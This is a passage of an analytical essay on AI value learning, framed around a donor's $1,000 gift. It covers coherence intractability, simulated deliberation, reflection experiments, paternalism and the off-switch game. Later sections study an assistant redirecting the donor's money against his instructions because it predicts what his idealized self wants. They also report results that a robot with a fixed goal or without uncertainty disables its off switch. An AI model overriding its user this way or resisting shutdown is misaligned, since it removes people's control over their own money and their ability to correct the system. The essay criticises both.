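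Thagard and Verbeurgt report encouraging results from a method that represents each element as a unit in a network. Each active unit raises the activity of the units it fits with and lowers the activity of those it conflicts with. The program updates all the units together until they stop changing, then accepts the elements whose units are active. Networks of more than 150 propositions, taken from scientific disputes and legal cases, settled in fewer than 200 rounds. Networks for finding analogies, with more than 400 units and 10,000 links, also settled in fewer than 200 rounds. The program picked *Romeo and Juliet* from 25 Shakespeare plays as the analogue of *West Side Story*.

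This is good evidence that some large coherence problems are manageable, but it doesn't show that a person's values form one of them. Van Rooij and Wright argue that if people do find the most coherent set of beliefs, we need to explain why real cases are easier than the worst ones. The separate groups in the donor's case would be one explanation, but reflection may connect them. For example, an argument that suffering matters whoever feels it connects his views about hens to his views about children, and possibly to his choices about food.

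Somebody also has to supply the constraints by judging which pairs of considerations fit, which conflict, and how strongly. Forty considerations form 780 pairs, so a donor who spends a minute on each pair would need 13 hours. A thousand beliefs form about 500,000 pairs, which would take him more than 8,000 hours.

Language models could take over much of this work. Huntsman and Thomas (2025) wrote a program that generates sets of propositions from a known network of constraints, then tested whether language models could rebuild the network from plain sentences. Models designed for reasoning gave promising results from a single prompt. *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (2025) applies the same approach to arguments. But Huntsman and Thomas could score the models because they had the original networks, and nobody has the correct network for the donor. An error in a single weight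 can change which division scores highest. If the link between loyalty and equality in his example had weight 5 instead of 2, then accepting the nets, equality and loyalty together would score 15 and beat the two divisions that tie at 14.

### Settling for nearly the best

If the best division is too hard to find, the assistant could look for one nearly as good. The crudest method that Thagard and Verbeurgt discuss takes the elements one at a time, puts each on whichever side satisfies more weight, and never revisits a choice. The result depends heavily on the order of the elements, so the method can accept the weaker of two rival hypotheses just because it came first. Thagard and Verbeurgt suggest that people with limited attention and memory may reason partly this way, which would help explain why a donor who hears two arguments in different orders might reach different conclusions.

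A much better method adapts an algorithm by Goemans and Williamson. Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that it can guarantee at least 0.878 of the greatest possible weight. In their tests it gave the same results as the network method, except for ties.

The guarantee covers the total weight, but the donor cares about which elements he accepts. Suppose his most coherent set of values has weight 100 and supports nets, while a very different set has weight 90 and supports the theatre. A method that returns the second set still satisfies the guarantee. Better algorithms can narrow the range of acceptable scores, but assuming again that NP-hard problems have no fast solution, no fast algorithm can guarantee to narrow it beyond a certain point.

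Van Rooij objects more generally to this kind of appeal to approximation. Cognitive scientists often propose that the mind computes some function, discover that the function is intractable, and add that people use a heuristic, or shortcut, to compute it. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012) argue in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* that this explanation doesn't work, because the shortcut computes a different function, and wherever the two functions give different answers, at most one can describe what people do. They recommend revising the theory instead. Approximation also doesn't always make a problem easier. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij made this point about probabilistic reasoning in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, and Stenseke's survey lists several problems that stay NP-hard when an approximate answer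 will do.

An engineer can ignore part of this objection because she isn't trying to explain how people think. If a shortcut reliably leads to gifts the donor is glad he made, it hardly matters which function the shortcut computes. The objection is stronger if the donor's values are defined as the most coherent set. Then, whenever the shortcut failed to find that set, the assistant would be replacing his values with something else, and someone would have to explain why the substitute should have any authority over him.

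The engineer could follow van Rooij's advice and revise the target. She could define the donor's idealized values as what he would conclude after ten years of thought, whether or not his conclusions were as coherent as possible. His own brain could do that much thinking in 10,000 hours, so NP-hardness can't make the answer infeasible to compute. It does suggest that a real person's conclusions will often fall short of perfect coherence, even after very long reflection. But the engineer would then have to choose how a limited thinker should reflect, including which shortcuts he may take, and Carlsmith's doubts about privileged procedures apply to that choice too.

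### Predicting the result without the reflection

Another reply is that the assistant only has to predict what the donor would conclude on reflection, without carrying out the reflection itself. People often make such predictions. The donor's wife, for example, may know without going through his reasons one by one that he will keep giving to the theatre.

Cognitive scientists similarly reply that people behave as if they performed difficult calculations without performing them. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of "as if"-explanations*, point out that whether this helps depends on what "as if" means. For a value learner, it matters whether a predictor always matches the result of a hard calculation or only usually does. A predictor that always matches is itself a method of solving the hard problem, so it can't be fast in every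 case. If it only usually matches, it is an approximation, and the engineer needs to know when it fails.

The difficulty may also move to finding a good predictor. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) argue that three theories in which evolution gave people efficient ways to think all leave evolution with an intractable problem to solve. Training a neural network could also require solving an intractable problem, and Stenseke lists proofs that learning even some simple kinds of rule is NP-hard in the worst case.

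In practice, though, training works much better than you would expect from such proofs. Stenseke himself says that theorists can explain surprisingly little about why. So the complexity results give little reason to think that a network couldn't learn to predict reflection if it had enough examples. An approval-directed agent needs examples of what people think after a few hours, which somebody can collect, but there are no examples of what people think after ten years of reflection.

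### Leike's simulated deliberation

The best-known proposal for simulating deliberation with language models is *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023), by Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI. Its subtitle describes the aim as building towards CEV. Leike started from mini-publics, which are small groups of randomly chosen citizens who study a question, debate it and reach a decision. A reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and chatbots face millions of questions about values. At $300,000 each, a million mini-publics would cost $300 billion.

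He proposed four steps.

1. Engineers collect questions about values that a chatbot has to handle, such as what to reply when somebody asks about abortion.
2. They pay people from varied backgrounds to deliberate about these questions, with AI systems supplying facts and possible compromises, and record the discussions. Each participant also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions that shape their views.
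3. They train a language model to imitate each participant, given that participant's page.
4. When a new question comes up, copies of the model with different backgrounds debate it, and a rule such as voting turns the debate into an answer.

Leike imagined a button beside every ChatGPT reply that would let a user challenge it and start a simulated debate. He didn't want simulations to replace real mini-publics or other democratic bodies for important decisions.

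Leike estimated that a dollar would buy tens of hours of simulated deliberation, based on the price of generating text. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, wrote about 200 times more cheaply than the fastest typist on the US minimum wage. At 30 hours per dollar, simulating the 30,000 hours behind the engineer's careful judgments would cost $1,000, compared with $600,000 in wages. Simulating the donor's ten years of thought would cost about $330, a third of his annual gift. Ten years of reflection involve more than typing, so a simulation that captured the donor's moods and experiences might cost far more. But for discussions that people mostly carry out in words, the objection that simulation is too expensive already looked weak in 2023.

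Leike's method leaves out much of what makes CEV ambitious, because he wanted to represent people's present values, while CEV would require the simulated people to change their views over time. He considered making simulated participants smarter without altering their values an important long-term problem, since education tends to change what people care about. When real people's values changed, engineers would have to record new deliberations and retrain the model. He acknowledged that this would limit moral progress to the speed at which humans make it.

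Researchers have since built systems that do parts of this work. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* discusses the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that helps a group find a statement its members can agree on. The system predicts how each participant would rank the candidate statements and uses the predictions to simulate an election. This takes seconds, while a human mediator needs several minutes. The system saves mediators' time, but real participants still have to give their own opinions. Other researchers have prompted GPT-4o to simulate whole deliberations, and they recommend these simulations for purposes such as training facilitators.

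Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx used real deliberation as a standard for judging whether language models influence people's opinions in a good way. In a randomized experiment for their benchmark, DeliberationBench, 4,088 Americans discussed 65 policy proposals with six leading models. The researchers compared the resulting changes of opinion with those recorded in four earlier Deliberative Polls, which survey people before and after they study and discuss an issue. Reusing polls that somebody else had already run kept costs down, but the benchmark still needed thousands of participants, and the approach can't score a question on which nobody has held such a poll.

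### What cheaper computing would change

If computing became a thousand times cheaper, simulating the donor's ten years of thought would cost 33 cents instead of $330. The exhaustive search for his most coherent values would gain little, because each extra consideration doubles the work. In the 37 years it took to handle 60 considerations, it could now handle about 70. Approximate searches would benefit much more, since their running time grows slowly as considerations are added.

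Some human work would also take less time. Leike wanted AI systems to do as much of the research as possible, so that people could focus on the value judgments. If this cut the time per judgment from three hours to one, the engineer's 10,000 careful judgments would take 10,000 hours instead of 30,000. But the AI systems would then have chosen most of the facts and compromises that people considered, and the engineer would need a way to check whether those choices had swayed the results.

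Anyone using a simulated mini-public would also have to test it. Leike considers three measures. The model's error on recorded discussions is easy to compute, but it mostly reflects choices of wording. Participants can rate how well the model represents them, which takes some of their time. The third measure, whether a simulated mini-public reaches the same decision as a real one, is the closest to what matters and the most expensive. A hundred comparisons at $300,000 each would cost $30 million. Even if the simulation matched every time, its true error rate on similar questions could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

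A real mini-public can deliberate for only a few weeks, so those comparisons would still provide no labels for checking a simulation of ten years' thought.

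## What experiments on human reflection have found

Researchers have studied reflection over periods from fifteen seconds to a long weekend, and have sometimes questioned the same people again weeks or months later. These periods are far shorter than the ten years in the donor's procedure, but they are long enough to see whether people resolve their own contradictions, whether they reach the same view by different routes, and how hard that view would be to predict.

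### People who see their own contradictions

Economists describe consistent choice with axioms, which are rules such as transitivity, where anyone who chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C. People often break these rules, and their choices alone don't show whether they made a mistake or don't accept the rule. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) let participants say which it was.

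The 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, considered six axioms, drawn as diagrams with coloured circles standing for lotteries. For each axiom, they could let it make a later choice for them or make that choice themselves, and real money could depend on the decision. They chose the axiom about 85% of the time. The researchers also offered the opposite of each axiom (so that A over B and B over C led to C over A), and subjects chose those only about 10% of the time, which suggests they weren't just agreeing with everything. Subjects then chose between lotteries on which earlier subjects had tended to break the axioms. Finally, the researchers showed them each axiom they had accepted beside any of their choices that broke it, and they could change the choices, drop the axiom, do both or leave everything as it was.

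Across 468 conflicts between an axiom and a subject's lottery choices, subjects changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47%, dropped the axiom in 13%, and left the contradiction in place in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck define a mistake as a violation that a person would not keep once they understood what the axiom and their choices implied, so they count the 47% as mistaken choices. In effect, the subject supplies the normative assumption that a value learner needs.

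The 37% are harder to interpret. Some of these people may have left their contradictions alone because they wanted to finish, not because they had thought about them and wanted to keep them. Subjects left 31% of contradictions alone at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last, though that difference could be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, subjects had to pay a dollar to choose for themselves, so they accepted more rules and ran into more conflicts. In that version, the share of contradictions left alone rose from 33% to 65%.

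A subject may be able to fix a contradiction in several ways. Suppose the donor agrees that his circular ranking (theatre over food bank, food bank over hospice, hospice over theatre) can't be right. He can make it consistent by reversing any one of the three preferences. Reversing the first puts the food bank on top, reversing the second puts the hospice on top, and reversing the third puts the theatre on top, so his wish to be consistent doesn't determine where the $1,000 goes.

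### Coherent in January, and again in February

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, gave 596 Cornell students repeated chances to reconsider hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The researchers presented the same decisions in seven forms, for example as a gamble in two stages and as a single gamble with the same overall odds. When a student's answers to two forms disagreed, the student saw both on one screen and said whether it made sense to choose differently. The researchers asked some students to come back two to four weeks later, and 237 returned and repeated the whole procedure.

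Those 237 students began with 22.4% of the inconsistencies they could have had and finished the second session with 8.4%. Circular rankings fell from 38.1% of the possible cases to 5.3%. As a placebo, the researchers also invited students to reconsider pairs of answers that were already consistent. Students changed 1.9% of those, compared with 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs, so the invitation alone doesn't explain the revisions.

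One kind of inconsistency did not decline. Students sometimes made a different investment choice depending on whether they had turned down a safe option earlier or had never been offered it. They did this in 13.9% of the possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end. Benjamin and colleagues allow that these students may care about what they gave up, in which case correcting them would be wrong.

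Reconsidering removed more than three fifths of the students' inconsistencies within a session, but it made their choices only a little more stable between sessions. Some of the inconsistencies had come back by the start of the second visit. Students' final answers matched across the two visits 72.2% of the time, up from 68.1% for their initial answers. Most students had faced different sums of money on the two visits, but even among those who faced the same sums, the figures were only 77.7% and 72.5%. A donor could likewise reach a consistent set of views in January and a different one in February.

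In 45.7% of revisions, the students said that they had made a mistake the first time, and in 38.4% they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both answers in favour of the axioms, because they think deliberation helped the students understand their own preferences. A critic can take the second answer literally and argue that the procedure created new preferences rather than uncovering old ones.

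### A different procedure, a different verdict

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck had made the axioms look too appealing. An axiom will seem sensible beside its absurd opposite, so they left the opposites out. They called each rule a "choice assistant" instead of a "decision rule". They also used lotteries that gave people a possible reason to break the axioms, and told subjects what each lottery would pay in the same event.

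In one problem, both lotteries pay €30 with a 20% chance. Lottery 1 pays €9 with a 42% chance and lottery 2 pays €9 with a 38% chance, and otherwise they pay nothing. Under the dominance axiom, people should choose lottery 1, because it has the same chance of paying €30 and a higher chance of paying €9. But the lotteries pay their prizes in different events, and there is a 20% chance that lottery 1 pays nothing while lottery 2 pays €30. Someone who would hate to have missed the €30 could choose lottery 2 and stand by that choice after seeing the axiom.

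The main analysis covered 237 subjects in Bonn and four axioms, or 948 cases. In about a quarter of these cases, a subject broke an axiom in a way the researchers thought they could interpret clearly. They classed roughly 70% of these violations as intentional, because the subject kept breaking the axiom after seeing the conflict and finally declined to use it for help. They classed the rest as mistakes.

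The two experiments used different people, lotteries and rules for sorting the answers, so the change of procedure may not explain all of the difference. The 70% may also be too high because, as Nielsen and Rehbeck point out, a person who declines to let a rule choose for him may still agree with the rule and expect to follow it. But the disagreement is what one would expect if Carlsmith is right that no procedure for idealizing people is privileged. Showing a subject what he might regret and showing him a plain statement of the axiom both give him more information, so an engineer who wants to correct the donor's errors would have to decide how prominently to display each.

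The original result is also less general than it first appeared. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the Ohio data, accounting for how some subjects and some axioms had supplied far more of the conflicts than others. Subjects still revised their choices to fit the real axioms more often than to fit the opposites, but only two of the six axioms, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, produced the difference. Under the second, someone who picks an option from three should still pick it when one of the others is removed.

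Some of the remaining axioms produced little data to compare. Subjects who had accepted the opposite of the consistency axiom, for example, broke it only seven times, so the lack of a clear difference is weak evidence. Bayle and colleagues then repeated the experiment online with 451 Americans, using only the independence of irrelevant alternatives and an analysis plan they had registered in advance. They confirmed the main results, with smaller effects. They suspect that people may not notice when they violate the more complicated axioms, even when someone explains the violation to them.

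Nielsen and Rehbeck had seen something similar in an online study of 500 people, with a more complicated rule about mixing lotteries. Participants changed their choices in 31% of conflicts, both to fit this rule and to fit its opposite. That looks more like deference to whatever rule they had accepted than recognition of an error.

The same participants took a test of questions with tempting wrong answers, which psychologists use to measure how readily people reflect. Those with below-average scores changed their lottery choices in 36% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 17%. Those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either, at 27% and 30%. This is only a correlation, but it doesn't support the idea that people accept the axioms because they are good at reflecting.

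### The same question by another route

Moral philosophers practise reflection for a living, so irrelevant details might affect them less. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants judged versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway boxcar by causing one death, either by flipping a switch or more directly, such as by pushing a man into its path. The researchers varied the order of the cases.

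Researchers also varied the wording of some choices between two rescue plans. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless somebody acts. Some participants read that plan A saves 200 of them for certain, while plan B has a one in four chance of saving everyone. Others read that 600 people would die under plan A, which is the same outcome. People tend to prefer the certain plan when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

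Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and they had to wait at least fifteen seconds before answering. Order and wording substantially affected the philosophers' answers, at least as much as they affected those of the other academics. The instructions and delay did not reduce these effects, and neither did expertise in the issues concerned. People who said they already had a stable opinion were just as susceptible. An assistant should therefore be careful about taking the donor's word that his mind is made up.

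In an earlier study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found some signs that the order in which philosophers consider cases also affects which general principles they accept afterwards, though the pattern varied from principle to principle. If order does have this effect, its influence could survive long reflection, because people would go on to use the principles they had accepted to correct their other judgments.

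Fifteen seconds is probably too short for a fair test of reflection, though. Participants also saw each rescue scenario in only one wording and had to imagine the other. The Cornell students, who saw both forms of a decision on one screen, removed many of their inconsistencies. So showing people several versions may correct for wording, and an assistant could easily describe a charity to the donor both by the children it reaches and by those it misses. It can't correct for order in the same way, because once the donor has heard the arguments in one order, he can't hear them for the first time in another.

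Deliberative Polls come closer to long reflection. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports on one that brought 523 American voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. The voters read balanced briefings, discussed five issues in groups of about 13, and questioned experts who disagreed with one another. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without attending. To measure changes of view, the researchers scored each person from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative), using 26 proposals on which Republicans and Democrats had started far apart.

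| Issue | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |

By the end of the weekend, the average positions of the two parties had moved closer on 20 of the 26 proposals, while the control group had hardly changed. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) found that the voters' hostility towards the other party had also fallen a great deal. Ten months later, most of the movement on policy had reversed, except on health care, where the average was almost exactly the same as at the end of the weekend. But when the researchers compared the participants with the control group, the lasting effects on policy views seemed to disappear.

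It isn't obvious which of these answers was the voters' considered view. Fishkin and colleagues favour the answer given at the end of the weekend, when the arguments were fresh in people's minds, and they don't think it matters for public consultation if that view fades later. A critic could say that the weekend answer partly reflected the hotel, the company and the choice of briefings, and that this influence wore off at home. But people went home to a bitter election campaign, which was not a neutral setting. The scores are consistent with both accounts, and also with people forgetting their reasons.

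A year later, however, the participants still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote, and then in how they voted. The researchers attribute this to greater engagement with politics. Perhaps a weekend of thinking about charity would have a longer effect on how closely the donor follows the subject than on where he sends his money.

All of the voters in Dallas also went through broadly the same procedure. Republicans and Democrats moving closer together shows that different people can converge under that procedure. It doesn't show whether one person would reach the same view under a different procedure, which is the question Carlsmith's argument concerns.

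Some researchers want to ask people directly which changes of view are improvements. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems need models of value that can distinguish a change a person would endorse on reflection from drift caused by pressure or manipulation. They say work on such models is still mostly theoretical. In 2024, three of them, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, asked participants to judge which values were wiser and collected the judgments in what they called a moral graph.

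Widespread agreement about which values are wiser would be evidence that people's views tend in a common direction. But people make these judgments from their current views, so readers whom Carlsmith's novel had turned into egoists would call egoism wiser. A researcher would therefore need judgments from people who had moved in each direction. If donors who switched from the theatre to nets call the switch wise, and so do donors who switched from nets to the theatre, the graph has arrows in both directions and doesn't help the assistant choose.

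### Predicting a considered answer

Language models can imitate a person when given their past answers, or an interview with them, and asked to reply as they would. Researchers often call such a simulation a digital twin. Park and colleagues (2024) simulated about 1,000 people. Since people don't always repeat their own answers, it makes sense to compare a twin's accuracy with how consistently the person answers the same questions again.

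The Cornell results show how to read such a comparison. Students who faced the same sums on both visits gave the same final answer 77.7% of the time. Suppose that every choice has two options and that a student picks the one he leans towards with probability p, independently on each visit. His two answers then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

This equals 0.777 when p is about 0.87. A model that always predicted the option a student leans towards would be right 87% of the time, so it would predict his later answer better than his own earlier answer does. If instead the students were certain about some choices and tossed a coin for the rest, no model could do better than 77.7%. The highest accuracy a model could achieve is therefore between 78% and 87%. A twin could reach it just by learning what each student usually says, without learning how he reflects.

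A digital twin that perfectly predicts the answers people give when asked again may still fail to predict the answers they would give after deliberating. In the Dallas poll, a forecast of no change would have missed the average score on immigration by 1.17 points at the end of the weekend, but by only 0.33 ten months later. On the economy, the error would have shrunk from 0.53 to 0.08. The forecast improves as the effects of deliberation fade, so a researcher who used only the later survey as ground truth might give a high score to a model that had learned nothing about reflection.

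Accepting a principle also turned out to be a poor predictor of following it. In Ohio, subjects who had accepted an axiom broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, a difference that could be chance. In Bonn the figures were 41% and 39%. If the donor tells his assistant that he believes in giving where it does most good, the assistant may learn little about what he will do when the theatre's appeal arrives.

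In none of these experiments did a model put on record, beforehand, what each individual would say after reflecting.

### The missing experiment

People call some of their own choices mistakes, and placebos and control axioms rule out the simplest explanations for this. Proponents of reflective learners can fairly cite this as support for correcting a few clear errors, but it doesn't support the claim that reflection would lead the donor to one answer about his gift. Critics have good evidence that procedure and timing affect people's answers, but results from a fifteen-second delay and a weekend that people partly forgot don't show that careful reflection would never converge.

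To learn more, researchers would have to take the same people through several procedures, record a learner's predictions beforehand, and question everyone again months later. Suppose they recruit 1,500 people who each give to a local charity. Each participant divides $1,000 among that charity, malaria nets, animal welfare and any other causes they name, then does it again a week later. The difference between the two answers shows how much a participant's choices vary when nothing has happened in between. The researchers pay out the money for one participant in ten, chosen at random, so that people have a reason to take the question seriously.

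The learner then studies each person's records and an interview. It predicts how the person will divide the money after each of four procedures and six months after the last one, and the researchers leave the predictions with someone outside the project. Each procedure takes three hours. One presents the argument for nets and then the argument for animals, and another reverses the order. A third gives facts about the charities with no arguments, and the fourth is a small-group discussion. The researchers randomly assign 300 people to start with each procedure, then move them to another every three months. The remaining 300 participants only answer the questions, on the same dates.

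People are fresh only for their first procedure, but assigning the order at random makes up for much of this. The people who start with the argument for nets will on average resemble those who start with the argument for animals. If individual gifts to nets have a standard deviation of $300, the difference between the two groups' averages will have a margin of error of about $48, small enough to detect a sizeable effect of order. The learner predicts what each person would say after starting with either argument. The researchers observe only one of these answers, but because chance decided which, the learner's accuracy on the observed answers is a fair estimate of its accuracy on the unobserved ones.

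Its score should be compared with those of two simpler forecasts, one that nobody will change and one that each participant makes about himself. At $20 an hour, the reflection would cost $288,000, and the gifts would add $150,000. The total of $438,000 is roughly the price of one and a half of the mini-publics that Leike hoped to replace.

At the last follow-up, half of the participants would first read a page of the reasons they gave at the time. If reading it brings back their earlier views, they had mostly forgotten why they held them. If it makes no difference, they probably no longer find the reasons convincing. The Dallas poll could not distinguish between these explanations. The researchers would also ask each person which of their answers they would want an assistant to act on. Otherwise, the researchers would have to decide which answer was that person's considered view.

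If most people divided the money in much the same way after every procedure and stood by it six months later, the choice of procedure would matter less for gifts like these than one would expect from Carlsmith's argument, at least over a few hours of thought. If different procedures led people to different answers, and people kept the first answer they reached, an accurate learner could predict the donor's answer under each procedure but not which procedure he should use. If the learner could not predict people's answers after three hours better than a forecast of no change, there would be little reason to trust its predictions for ten years.

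## Paternalism and the authority to override

Suppose a learner did well in that experiment, and the donor's assistant can predict fairly reliably that he would give to malaria nets after more thought. It is still his money, and critics usually call it paternalism if the assistant acts on such a prediction without his consent.

### Advising, delaying and redirecting

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that an act is paternalistic towards someone if it interferes with their liberty or autonomy, they haven't consented to it, and it is done only because the person acting believes it will make them better off.

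If the assistant sends the money to nets against the donor's instructions, it clearly meets the first two conditions. The third is less clear, because the nets help children abroad and not the donor. An assistant that redirected the gift because the children needed it would be taking his money for a good cause, which is a different wrong. But a reflective learner redirects it because it estimates he would want this. It acts for the sake of his values, though not his comfort, and most people would probably call that paternalism too.

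Holding the payment for a week interferes less. It isn't paternalistic if he told the assistant in January to hold every gift until he had compared three charities, because he consented to the delay. Without such an arrangement, even a short delay interferes a little, and one that lasts until the theatre's appeal has closed amounts to a refusal.

*Internal and External Paternalism* defines paternalism broadly enough to include interference with a person's decision-making, so advice can be paternalistic even if the donor is free to ignore it. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses a distinction that the philosophers Hausman and Welch draw between rational persuasion and "shaping", which means using flaws in someone's decision-making to get him to choose one option. An assistant that tells the donor what nets cost and how many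 deaths they prevent is persuading him. If it brings up nets whenever he has just read sad news, it is shaping his choice, even though it never touches his bank account.

### Consent from a self he does not recognise

The objection to redirecting the gift can be put as an argument.

1. Nobody may redirect a competent adult's money without his consent, or at least without giving him a fair chance to contest the reason.
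2. The learner has only a prediction that his idealized self would consent.
3. That prediction isn't his consent, and he may not even recognise the idealized self as himself.
4. He can't contest the prediction, because the learner treats his objections as the views of a man who hasn't finished thinking.
5. So the learner may not redirect his money, even if its prediction is correct.

The fourth premise makes this worse than an ordinary dispute. If a bank claimed that the donor had authorised a payment, he could show that he hadn't, but he has no way to show that he wouldn't authorise it after ten years of thought, as the assistant claims. His anger doesn't count as evidence either, because the model has already accounted for it.

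In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin (1958) described a political version of this danger. He distinguished negative freedom, roughly a matter of which doors are open to a person, from positive freedom, being master of one's own life. He thought governments and movements had used the idea of positive freedom to control and repress people. They could do so by identifying a person with a "real" or "ideal" self, a phrase that *A Third Concept of Liberty*, an essay in the London Review of Books, traces to the philosopher Bernard Bosanquet. If a man is free when his rational self is in charge, then people who consider themselves more rational can force him to do what that self supposedly wants and claim to be freeing him. TheCollector's *Isaiah Berlin’s Two Concepts of Liberty* quotes Berlin's description of an educated elite who "may exercise compulsion to rationalise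 the irrational section of society".

An assistant could make the same move. The donor finds that the theatre never got the money, and the assistant tells him that he gave it to nets, where "he" means his idealized self. On this account, nobody interfered with him. An assistant that admitted to acting against his wishes would do him the same wrong, but he would at least know what to object to.

Berlin warns about how people use the idea of a real self, but he doesn't show that idealized values are a fiction. Misdirecting $1,000 is also far less serious than what governments have done. But a company whose assistant manages gifts for ten million people would have considerable power over where charitable money goes.

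### "As judged by themselves"

Richard Thaler, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, tried to make paternalism respectful. They support "nudges", which change how a choice is presented without removing any options. Their stated aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves".

This standard is better than it may seem after Berlin. A parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate overrides a real wish, without pretending that the child has made a mistake by the child's own standards. Thaler and Sunstein claim less authority than the parent does. In some cases their standard gives a clear answer. Infante and colleagues mention energy markets where households buy the same product from a more expensive supplier, and nobody objects to calling that a mistake. Similarly, if the donor pays the theatre through a website that keeps 8% when another keeps 2%, he is unlikely to resent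 a suggestion to switch.

Thaler and Sunstein also argue that influence is often unavoidable. In their best-known example, customers in a cafeteria tend to take whatever food is most prominent, and the director has to put something at the front. An assistant that shows the donor a list of charities likewise has to put one first.

Thaler and Sunstein's standard is much harder to apply when the person has no settled judgment. They appeal to what people would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues call reconstructing those choices "preference purification". They argue that it treats a human being as an "inner rational agent" trapped inside a psychological shell, and that nobody has explained how this inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

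Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden imagine Joe, a cafeteria customer who picks cream cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and all published information. He knows exactly what the cake would do for his pleasure and the fruit for his health. If these facts don't determine which is better overall, he makes no error in reasoning by taking whichever is in front. His choice then depends on where the cafeteria's director puts the cake, so she can't use his choice to decide where to put it. Similarly, if an AI assistant lists charities for a donor, the donor's idealized self might pick whichever comes first.

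Purification may not need an inner agent. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends it using structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how he reached them. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, suggests that purified preferences are the ones a person should have, given their underlying desires and commitments. But she thinks purification often fails even so. Suppose you are choosing between a small, tasteful flat with a short commute and a large, tacky one near the woods. Rationality may require you to form a definite preference, but it doesn't follow that there is a definite preference you ought to form. Until you make up your mind, it may be indeterminate which flat is better for you by your own standards.

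If the donor is undecided in this way, an assistant that redirects his gift is making up his mind for him rather than correcting a mistake. Thoma allows that someone could justify a precise answer on objective grounds, for example by counting the lives that nets save. That person could no longer claim to defer entirely to the donor.

Thoma distinguishes her criticism from an epistemic one, for which she cites Rizzo and Whitman. They argue that planners lack adequate methods for finding out people's purified preferences, even if these exist. For instance, suppose an assistant tries to correct the donor's inertia. The donor may have set up a yearly payment because he knows he puts things off, in which case he has already corrected for it. He may also have two biases that roughly cancel out, so that correcting one would make his choices worse. The epistemic criticism is probably weaker against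 a personal assistant than against a government, because the assistant can study one man for years while the government has to set a single policy for millions.

### The off-switch game

Some AI researchers hoped that a system uncertain about what people wanted would have its own reason to defer to them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with a robot and a human who can switch it off. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. The robot in the paper instead tries to maximise value for the human, without knowing exactly what she values.

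The robot can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. Let U be the action's value to the human, and let being switched off have value 0. A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is then worth

E[max(U, 0)],

the average of U with all the bad cases replaced by zero. This can't be lower than the value of acting at once, E[U], or of switching off, which is 0. Suppose the donor's assistant is 90% sure that redirecting his gift is worth 1,000 to him, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it would cost him 1,000. Acting at once is worth 800. If he always answers correctly and asking is free, asking is worth 900, because he prevents the one mistake in ten.

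People don't always answer correctly, though. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. To study such cases, they assume that the human is noisily rational and that the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is then

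Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, π′(U) measures how strongly her answer responds to that value, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is uncertain and her answers are informative, and less when it expects its best guess to have high value and she is likely to overrule it.

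Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be too unsure to do anything useful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance. But the robot does need some uncertainty: *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reports a proof that a robot with no uncertainty will disable its off switch if the human is imperfectly rational.

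In all of these models, the human's authority depends on what she knows. The robot defers to her only because her answer is useful evidence. According to the paternalism objection, the donor has a different kind of authority, which he has because the money is his.

### What overconfidence costs

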